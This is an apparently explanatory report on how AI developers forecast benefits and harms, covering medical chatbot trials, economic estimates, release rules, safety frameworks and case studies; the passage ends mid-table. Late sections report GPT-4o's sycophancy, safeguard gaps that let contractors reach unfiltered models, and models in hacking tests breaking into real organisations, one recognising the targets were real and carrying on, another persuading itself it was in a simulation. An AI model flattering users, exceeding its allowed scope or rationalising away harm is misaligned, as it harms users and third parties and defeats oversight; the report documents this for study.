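Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of illnesses and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. They randomly assigned some people to use one of three language models and let the others use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5%.

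In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people with chatbots did no better than those without. A forecast based on the models' accuracy on their own would have predicted a large benefit. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) attributes the shortfall largely to users giving the models incomplete or misleading information.

Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients, which is much cheaper than recruiting 1,298 people. The simulated patients did not predict how badly real people would do. Later work on other tasks helps explain why. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start. For example, a real parent might type "hes burning up what do i give" to the health company's assistant, while a simulated one might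 include the child's age, weight and other medicines in the first message. The simulated users also objected less often when a conversation went wrong, and many rated the AI higher than people did.

Simulations can also be too pessimistic. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), AI agents succeeded on 45.2% of tasks with American users. Tests with simulated users overestimated success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones.

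Written test cases also have problems. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases treatable at home. In response, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such failures depend partly on how the test is set up.

Some of the missing benefit may be easy to recover. Hua and colleagues sent three models messages such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning", from an imaginary patient who turns out to have diabetes and to have skipped an insulin injection. They tested four cases like this, and in 9 of the 12 conversations the model gave self-care advice in its first reply, before the patient had answered any questions. After the researchers added a short instruction to ask the most important questions first, none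 of the 12 first replies gave such advice. The test was very small, with one run for each case and model, and the instruction did not always lead the models to ask about the decisive fact.

Breda and colleagues, mostly from Google, tried a similar idea on a much larger scale. They used the Fitbit app to randomly assign 13,917 people with real symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user before naming possible causes. The interviewing versions were 28% more accurate on average.

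These results were better than anyone would have expected from older products. Earlier online symptom checkers were right in about 20% to 40% of cases, while the chatbot's list of five possible causes included the right one about 78% of the time. The chatbot's lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, although the doctors could not ask their own questions. But these figures measure the accuracy of the lists, whereas Bean and colleagues measured what people concluded. The study does not show that anyone chose better care as a result, and the researchers could check the lists only for the 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis from a health professional.

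Doctors are better placed than patients to notice a wrong answer, but they miss some too. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes a trial with 46 doctors and 736 decisions about skin conditions. The model gave wrong answers to some of the questions, and the invitation did not mention this. The model improved the doctors' accuracy but also led them to accept some of its wrong answers.

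### Estimates for a whole economy

To estimate the benefit to an economy, researchers usually multiply the share of work that AI affects by the average saving on that work. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would affect about 4.6% of the American economy's work within ten years and reduce its cost by an average of 14.4%:

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

The result is a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade. Nobody can check the total yet, but both inputs are open to dispute. Acemoglu took the savings from early experiments with AI at work, and newer models may save more. If AI affected 20% of work instead of 4.6%, the total would rise to 2.9%.

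The first input depends heavily on adoption, which a test such as GDPval cannot predict. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because rules, habits and procedures had to change. AI is spreading faster but very unevenly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. In some countries over half the population uses AI, but in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%.

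Multiplying also leaves out anything that AI makes possible for the first time, such as a medical opinion for someone with no doctor nearby, and harm to other people, unless someone subtracts that harm separately.

### Why benefit forecasts are less rigorous

Severe harms are rare, but each has a date and victims, so journalists and researchers can record it. Benefits are often small and spread over many people. If the health company's assistant saves a million parents ten minutes each a month, that adds up to about 167,000 hours a month, but no parent will report such a small saving to a database. The company would have to run a trial to find out whether the assistant really saves that time.

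Sellers also have a reason to publish high estimates. OpenAI put the claim of 100-fold speed in its announcement and the 1.12-fold estimate for GPT-5 in the appendix to a research paper. Companies forecast their sales carefully and can soon check the forecasts against their accounts, but sales don't measure benefit, because customers can pay for something that doesn't help them.

Regulators seldom ask for a figure for benefits, since most laws on AI assessments cover only harms. Research also emphasises harms. For example, Bengio and colleagues' report, for which over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, deliberately focuses on risks and mentions benefits only briefly.

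Companies use A/B tests to check single features, but they are less likely to check whether the whole product leaves people better off. That would require comparing users with people who don't have the product.

### Use and willingness to pay as evidence

People often argue that this checking is unnecessary because people show how much they value a product by using it. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults reported using an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. They presumably benefited, even if only from reassurance or a quicker answer.

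Economists measure such benefits by asking people the least money they would accept to give up a product, then subtracting what they pay for it. The difference is called consumer surplus. If a parent would accept no less than $20 a month to give up the assistant and pays $5, the surplus is $15. The method can count benefits that a trial misses. For example, some programmers in METR's first trial found work with AI less tiring, which timing their work would not show.

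METR asked a version of this question in its survey, and the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR calls this weak evidence because nobody had to pay, some people offered more than their whole estimated salary, and the salary estimates came from Claude. Employees are also the wrong people to ask about the full value of their work, since most of that value goes to their employers. METR suggests asking employers too, and taking the tools away from some respondents for a month so that their answers have consequences.

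The amount people will pay for a product also depends on how much they believe it helps them. After METR's first trial, the programmers thought AI had saved them 20% of their time, and they might well have paid for a tool that was slowing them down. Patients in the medical trial could not easily have known that a chatbot helped them no more than a search engine.

The sum people demand to give up a product is also hard to interpret when the product is habit-forming. A lonely person who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day might demand a large sum to stop, either because the chatbot is valuable to them or because stopping is painful, as it is for smokers who wish they had never started. Asking again after a month without the chatbot would help to tell these apart, because the sum should fall if it mostly reflected the habit.

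Finally, a customer's willingness to pay does not account for harm to other people. Criminals would pay well for the voice-cloning tool, and the figure would not include their victims' losses. The problem can arise even when nobody intends harm. Suppose 100 people apply for one job, and an AI tool can improve their applications. Each applicant may be willing to pay $20 for the tool because the others have it. If they all use it equally well, their chances are the same as before, and together they have spent $2,000.

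## How are risks and benefits weighed in the decision to release?

Large AI developers rarely add up all the benefits and harms a release might bring. Most of their written policies set limits on the most severe risks and leave the rest to executives' judgement. Anthropic's policy also requires the company to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, but its 2026 reports list benefits without estimating their value. Even a full estimate might not settle whether to release a product, because the answer can depend almost entirely on the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

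### Expected value and its weak point

The most direct method is to express every benefit and harm in money and subtract the expected harms from the expected benefits. Suppose a company expects a product to bring $200 million of benefits a year and $20 million of ordinary harms, such as mistakes that customers have to put right. There is also a small yearly chance, p, that the product will help someone cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. (The figures are invented.)

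balance = $200 million − $20 million − p × $1 trillion

| Yearly chance of disaster | Expected loss from disaster | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | +$170 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | +$80 million |
| 1 in 5,600 | $180 million | About zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | −$820 million |

Better estimates of the benefits hardly help with the decision. If the benefits were $400 million, twice what the company expected, the break-even probability would rise only from 1 in 5,600 to about 1 in 2,600. By contrast, the probabilities in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 100, and forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey disagreed by even more about the risk of a major outbreak.

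According to the blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 report on its own risks estimated how likely a well-resourced group is to develop and release a weapon much worse than COVID-19. The company put the chance that a given group tries at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, on purpose or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 200,000 for each group, and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 500. Ten such groups would give a range of about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the estimates Mowshowitz reports.

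If such an event cost $20 trillion, the expected loss would be between $100 million and $40 billion a year, and only some of it would be due to AI. Mowshowitz thought several of the inputs were too low, especially the chance of an accidental release.

The company can still use the calculation by working backwards. Managers can ask whether they are confident that the probability of disaster is below 1 in 5,600, rather than try to estimate it. The answer is obviously yes for a tool that tidies spreadsheets. If a model can plan laboratory work, they at least know how strong their evidence has to be.

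### Three decision rules

Weighing all the risks and benefits, as in this example, is the only rule under which a company counts the harm of withholding a product. If the health company's assistant makes one person ill each month but gets 300 people to a doctor sooner, refusing to release it means those 300 people wait longer to see a doctor.

A total does not show who gains and who loses. In the trillion-dollar example, the company and its customers share the $200 million, while people who never bought the product would suffer most of the harm from the disaster. They have not agreed to the risk, and no company could compensate them afterwards.

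The company's own calculation also differs from society's. Suppose the company is worth $10 billion and would earn $50 million a year from the product. Its shareholders can lose at most $10 billion, however large the disaster, so their break-even probability is $50 million ÷ $10 billion, or 1 in 200. A company that considered only its own finances would accept a risk 28 times as high as society should.

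A fixed limit on risk protects bystanders better than weighing risks against benefits. For example, a company might refuse to release any product with more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of contributing to a disaster, however much the product could earn. The company can commit to the limit before any money is at stake, and it does not need to forecast benefits, which sellers tend to exaggerate.

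A fixed limit still requires an estimate of the probability. It also ignores benefits, so a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year would block a model that would speed up cancer research if its risk were 1 in 90,000, but allow a toy with little benefit if its risk were 1 in 110,000. And if the limit applies to each product separately, 100 products that only just meet it add up to a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year.

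The third rule is to release a product if it adds little to the risk that already exists. For example, if criminals can already download an equally good voice-cloning tool, withholding a new one does little to protect people and deprives honest users of its benefits.

Judging a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what is already available, fails when every company does it. Suppose ten companies offer equally dangerous tools and a criminal needs only one. Withdrawing any single tool would not reduce the danger, so each company can correctly say that its own marginal risk is zero. The rule therefore gives no company a reason to stop, even though together they created the danger. It also lets the least careful company set the standard, because once that company releases a dangerous tool, the others can release equally dangerous ones and say they add no risk.

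Regulators of older hazards often combine fixed risk limits with a comparison of costs and benefits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), suggests that an industrial activity should not expose a member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. It treats a chance below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Chemical plants can use such numbers because they have decades of accident records, but AI developers have nothing similar for their worst risks.

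### Staged release as a way to buy information

David Collingridge (1980), in *The Social Control of Technology*, described a dilemma about timing. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Before launch, the health company can redesign its assistant in a few weeks. Five years later, local clinics may have closed their telephone lines because everyone uses the assistant, and withdrawing it would leave patients with nobody to ask.

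Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. A staged release is easier to correct because the company can learn from a small group of users before others come to depend on the product.

The health company can calculate the value of that information. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that its assistant will do $10 million of net good a year, and a 30% chance that it will do $40 million of net harm by discouraging people from seeing a doctor. Suppose also that three months of use will reveal which is true.

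| Choice | Expected result in the first year |
|---|---|
| Never release | $0 |
| Release to everyone, with no way to withdraw | −$5.0 million |
| Release to everyone, withdraw after three months if harmful | +$4.0 million |
| Release to 5% of users for three months, then to everyone if it is safe | +$5.2 million |

The company should not release the product to everyone at once, but a small trial is worth running. Most of the trial's benefit comes from being able to stop, and the rest comes from exposing fewer people in the meantime. The drawback is that if the assistant is good, 95% of users wait three months for it.

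The example assumes that the trial reveals the truth, which is reasonable for a common effect but not for a disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000.

Releasing a model in stages can also give other people time to prepare. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes how, in April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a model of the same class for general use that June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The selected organisations were not a typical sample of users, but they had the most to gain from finding security flaws before attackers did.

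### Publishing a model's weights

A company that publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters) cannot later withdraw the model, as in the second row of the table. Anyone can keep a copy, run it without monitoring, and train it further to remove its refusals.

Publishing weights also brings benefits that a company cannot offer otherwise. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patients' records elsewhere. Researchers can study the model's internal calculations, and users can keep using it if the developer changes its prices or closes down. For a small model with modest abilities, these benefits may easily outweigh the loss of control.

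Because a developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, it makes sense to require stronger evidence for that decision than for offering a service that the company can shut down. A developer can first offer the model through its own servers and publish the weights later, or start by publishing weaker versions. In 2019 OpenAI published its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes, the smallest in February and the largest in November, after reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Experience with the smaller versions applied to the larger ones only to the extent that they were similar.

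Keeping the weights private does not make a release fully reversible. Thieves may steal them, and competitors can train their own models on the released model's answers, which is called distillation. The new model may have some of the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards.

### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks and contains elements of all three decision rules. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version in December. Earlier versions committed the company to reduce its models' risks to an acceptable absolute level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic abandoned that approach in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

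Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, its staff estimate the risk that remains after safeguards. The report must include a "risk-benefit determination", which explains whether the company believes the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision and inform the board afterwards.

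Anthropic must follow a stricter procedure when it finds that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies continuing partly because it adds little to that risk. It must compare its safeguards with competitors', describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument that it adds little risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, must both approve the report.

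This makes the marginal argument harder to use casually. But Anthropic itself judges whether the industry's risk is high and whether the argument played a major role.

The determination also does not have to come before a release. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule rather than with each new model. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not require a new comparison of risks and benefits at that point.

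Anthropic promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost or help to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic clearly leads the field with such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

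### Other developers' frameworks

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta rely mainly on capability thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case, a structured argument that a particular use is acceptably safe. Meta's Frontier AI Framework identifies catastrophes to prevent, then assesses how much a model would contribute to each. The table describes the versions these companies published in 2025.

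| Developer | Rule for severe risks | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Explain regularly why benefits justify the remaining risks | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes also the board and trust |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | "High" capability requires sufficient safeguards before release, and "Critical" capability requires them during development too | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee |
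| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Models that reach a critical capability level need an adequate safety case before release | Internal governance bodies |
| Meta (February 2025) | No release if a model greatly helps towards a catastrophe, and no further development if it would uniquely enable one, unless safeguards reduce the risk | Senior leaders |

None of the other three frameworks requires the company to publish a comparison of risks and benefits. Their thresholds are less fixed than they look, because somebody has to decide which safeguards are "sufficient" or which safety case is "adequate".

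These policies also take marginal risk into account. Meta's word "uniquely" means that a model does not reach the highest risk level if existing tools would enable the same attack. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions limit the race to the bottom, but if several companies have similar clauses, one careless release can still lead all of them to weaken their rules.

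Thresholds sometimes affect release dates. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities. OpenAI has since released the model.

### How Anthropic argues that the benefits are sufficient

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assessed the company's activities as a whole. It rated the risk from automated research as "very low" and the risks from sabotage by AI and from known biological and chemical weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from new kinds of biological and chemical weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty. These ratings are not numerical, so readers cannot use them in an expected-value calculation. In the trillion-dollar example, a manager could call both 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000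 "low".

Anthropic described three kinds of benefit to weigh against the risks. It can put extra effort into valuable uses such as medicine and education, develop safety methods that other companies then adopt, and inform governments and the public about what its models do.

The section includes a few figures, such as discounts of 70% to 75% for charities and the more than 10,000 scientists who had used Anthropic's research connectors in the previous 28 days. But Anthropic did not estimate how much time the scientists saved or what they discovered, and it gave no total. It concluded that its work so far would "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because that work keeps the company in a position to do beneficial things.

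Anthropic was careful to count only benefits beyond those of the industry as a whole, so it did not claim credit for help that customers could have got from another company's model. By the same reasoning, it should subtract the harm it causes by speeding up its competitors. The report acknowledges that Anthropic may speed them up by attracting investment, revealing what is possible and giving others models to copy.

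Anthropic did not decide whether this acceleration is good or bad overall. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but it might also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. The company called the issue a meaningful caveat to its low risk ratings. But if acceleration is the largest effect of operating at the frontier, an assessment that omits it can't establish whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

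Anthropic also weighed the drawbacks of safeguards. Its strongest filters targeted known biological and chemical weapons. The company wrote that extending them to every use that might help create a new weapon could slow valuable research. It did not know whether reducing the risk to a very low level would justify slowing that research. It later leaned towards caution, and Mowshowitz describes the biology filters on its Mythos 5 model as "draconian". However, the August report also disclosed a long gap in their coverage.

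By August, Anthropic had raised its rating for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, Axios reported. The February report had said that if risks rose, its argument might have to rely more on the section on benefits.

Mowshowitz's summary of the August section lists many more activities, including delaying Mythos Preview, supporting state AI safety laws, and refusing to allow certain military and surveillance uses. The summary gives no estimate of what any of them achieved. Several are restraints, which reduce the harm Anthropic might do but do not directly benefit anyone. Mowshowitz paraphrases the argument as "You should see the other guy". He sees some merit in it and finds it predictable that Anthropic supports its own work, since the company "cannot be objective about this".

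Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) states that security teams used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and that the World Health Organization's Africa office now writes its reports on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, down from up to a day. These figures are specific enough to check, but they measure work done rather than its benefit. To estimate the benefit of finding the 33,000 flaws, Anthropic would have to estimate how many of them attackers would otherwise have exploited and how much damage they would have done.

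### Developers as judges of their own case

Anthropic's argument depends on its risk ratings, because modest benefits justify release only if the risks really are low. METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research and development and concluded that the evidence did not support the rating of "very low".

Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to show whether its Opus 4.6 model could do researchers' jobs, so the company relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Even a correct finding that the model could not replace researchers would not have addressed the risk that it might greatly speed up their work.

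METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on the report's evidence alone. By the time of METR's review, other tests had shown what Opus 4.6 could not do, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a whole field. Executives had approved a conclusion that METR considered right, but on weak grounds. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report and wrote a second review that took the planned changes into account.

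The August report got more outside attention. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The August report also includes Claude's review of the same risk assessment, according to the contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). That review can catch mistakes, but it isn't independent because Claude is the system under assessment.

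METR had much better access when it examined automated research again. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In its wider assessment, METR said that much of the confidential evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about it too.

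These METR reviews cover risks. The policy's questions for external reviewers are about the quality of the evidence and reasoning, disagreements, redactions and ways to reduce risk, but none mentions benefits. An outsider can therefore correct the company's assessment of the risks, but the company assesses the benefits alone.

Some critics object to the policy as well as the evidence. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that Anthropic had given up its promise to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and argued that a company can raise standards across the industry far more effectively if it is at the frontier. He also pointed to decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as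 delaying Mythos and strictly filtering biology questions.

A company's sacrifices are better evidence of good intentions than its promises, but they don't show that it estimates risks correctly. Amodei's main argument would justify staying at the frontier at almost any level of risk unless Anthropic also decides what would make it stop. The February report says the company's position should not be preserved "at all costs", but it sets no numerical limit on what Anthropic would accept to preserve it.

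### Model 2

The August report also disclosed an unreleased model, which Anthropic calls Model 2. Axios reported that Model 2 was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many of Anthropic's internal tasks, although the improvement was smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic wrote that it had no current plans to release Model 2 externally.

Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models that it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. The decision not to release Model 2 therefore does not necessarily mean that its risks outweighed its benefits.

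Anthropic's staff were already using Model 2 heavily to write code, generate data and work as an agent. Keeping it from the public prevents customers from misusing it, but does little to prevent sabotage inside the company or rapid automation of AI research, because both can begin with internal use. Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models. Its policy requires a Risk Report to cover an internal model only if Anthropic uses the model for large-scale, fully autonomous research, or decides that it could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or rapid research automation than earlier models.

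## Why have forecasts for particular products failed?

Developers have misjudged products because they measured the wrong thing, tested on the wrong people, or assumed that a safeguard was running when it wasn't. In 2026 they also learned that a test can do harm before there is any product to release. The four cases below each show one of these causes. (A flaw in the forecasting tool is another, and it produced OpenAI's large error on calculator hacking.)

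Only two of the developers had put a forecast in writing. Epic, a medical software company, had published accuracy figures, and Anthropic had published a risk rating. The other two forecasts were implicit in a decision to go ahead.

### GPT-4o and the wrong measure

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an updated GPT-4o model. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

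OpenAI published two accounts of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed training that put too much weight on users' immediate reactions and too little on how their use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, described the decision to release.

The company had tested the model in four ways. Automated tests covered maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests were mainly for catching harm by malicious users and bad answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff talked to the model to see how it felt to use, and a small share of users tried it in an A/B test.

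Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and several were worried about its tone. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody had told the testers to look for it, and none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI gave the automated and A/B test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

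The forecast that users would like the update was right about the people in the A/B test, but OpenAI mistakenly treated their approval as evidence that the update was good for them. Suppose 70% of parents give the health company's assistant a thumbs-up when it says a rash can wait, and 50% do when it says to see a doctor. A version that always says the rash can wait will score 20 points higher in the A/B test than one that always recommends a doctor, but it will miss every serious rash.

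The A/B test was also a poor check on this update because OpenAI had trained the model to do well on one of the test's measures. It had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training rewards, and its A/B tests count the same ratings.

Testing each change separately didn't reveal the problem either. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including the new reward, fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

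After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to block launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates and said it would announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

One case in which OpenAI's testers were right can't show how much weight their doubts deserve. OpenAI did not report how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they feel uneasy about half of all updates, blocking a launch whenever they do will stop many good updates.

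### The Epic sepsis model and the wrong population

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can kill a patient quickly, so hospitals want to detect it early. Epic, whose software stores patient records for many American hospitals, sold a model that used those records to calculate each patient's risk of sepsis and alerted staff when the risk was high. The model used ordinary statistics and was built years before today's chatbots.

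Epic measured the accuracy of its sepsis model by AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues (2021) found an AUROC of 0.63 when they tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital.

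*RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) treats this sepsis model as the standard example of a medical model that passed its developer's tests and failed in use. In the Michigan data, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. About 66 of every 1,000 hospitalisations involved sepsis, so the model caught about 22 of those cases and raised about 160 false alarms. Staff would have had to check eight alerts to find one patient with sepsis.

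Epic had built the model from the records of three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Other hospitals treat different patients and record their care differently. But Wong and colleagues also defined sepsis differently from Epic, so the change of hospital may account for only part of the fall in accuracy.

A newer case better isolates the effect of population. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe a model for predicting heavy bleeding after childbirth, which had performed well where its developers built it. Its AUROC was only 0.60 on 87,662 deliveries elsewhere, but rose to 0.75 after researchers refitted the model to local data. The patients and the outcome were the same before and after the refit, so the original model's poor fit to those patients must explain the difference.

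Even a test at the right hospital can miss failures for some groups of patients if only the average is reported. In one of Bellibatlu and colleagues' own tests, on 99,492 records of hospital patients with diabetes, the AUROC differed by 0.26 between groups of patients, which is more than the difference between Epic's figures and Michigan's.

Epic revised its model in 2022 and 2023. The health news site STAT reported in 2022 that the company had begun advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. A chatbot developer has the same problem when doctors write the test questions but patients ask the real ones, as the trial with 1,298 members of the public showed.

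### Anthropic's missing filters and the false assumption

In the first two cases, a developer misjudged how its model would behave. In the third, Anthropic misjudged its own safeguards.

Since May 2025, Anthropic has protected its most capable models with classifiers, separate programs that block conversations about making biological weapons. In August 2026, the company disclosed that until that April the classifiers had not covered the platforms on which outside contractors talk to its models and rate the answers (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges in eleven months.

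This happened because a setting meant for internal use switched off the blocking. It also switched off the logging, so no reviewer would have seen a dangerous conversation. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic worries about.

Anthropic's February 2026 report rated the risk from known biological and chemical weapons as very low. The gap was open at the time, and the report did not consider the contractor platforms. In August, Anthropic corrected the February rating to "low".

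A small gap in coverage can matter more than a weakness in the filter. Suppose a classifier blocks 95% of the dangerous requests it checks but covers only 90% of traffic. Of 1,000 dangerous requests, 900 reach the classifier and 45 of those get past it. The other 100 never reach it, so 145 succeed instead of the 50 the developer expects. If everyone sending dangerous requests discovers the gap and uses it, all 1,000 succeed. Red-teaming the classifier would not reveal the gap, because the testers' requests would all go through the classifier.

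To find out whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic had its Claude Sonnet 5 model read every message that people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| Contractors hired to do red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Other contractors | 62 | All |

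Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had either a harmful or a legitimate purpose. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real risk, partly because most conversations were short.

This is reassuring, but the evidence is weakest for the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer. The attacker's requests would then look like those of the other red-teamers, and staff read only 30 of the 378 transcripts in that group. By the rule of three, finding nothing in those 30 puts the upper bound on the share that staff could have missed at about 10%, or 38 transcripts. The review also depended on Sonnet 5 detecting dangerous messages. METR's reviews of the August report cover misalignment and automated research, but not this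 gap.

Anthropic worried most that it probably had other gaps like this one. Mowshowitz agreed, noting how long such mistakes last and how many conversations they affect. He added that if someone told him they had bypassed the classifiers, he would now suspect they had found a route the classifiers did not cover rather than a clever wording.

In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get direct access to models outside their assigned work. One of these models, Mythos Preview, ran without biological classifiers for about two weeks of the period when they had access. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web.

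### Harm during the tests

Developers test a model before release on the assumption that any dangerous behaviour will appear where it can't hurt anyone. In 2026 this assumption proved wrong at several organisations.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April.

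The tests were exercises in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, they did have internet access. The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

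| Model | What it did | What it did about the signs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into one company's systems in four runs and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised each time that the system was real, and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's systems | Reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation |
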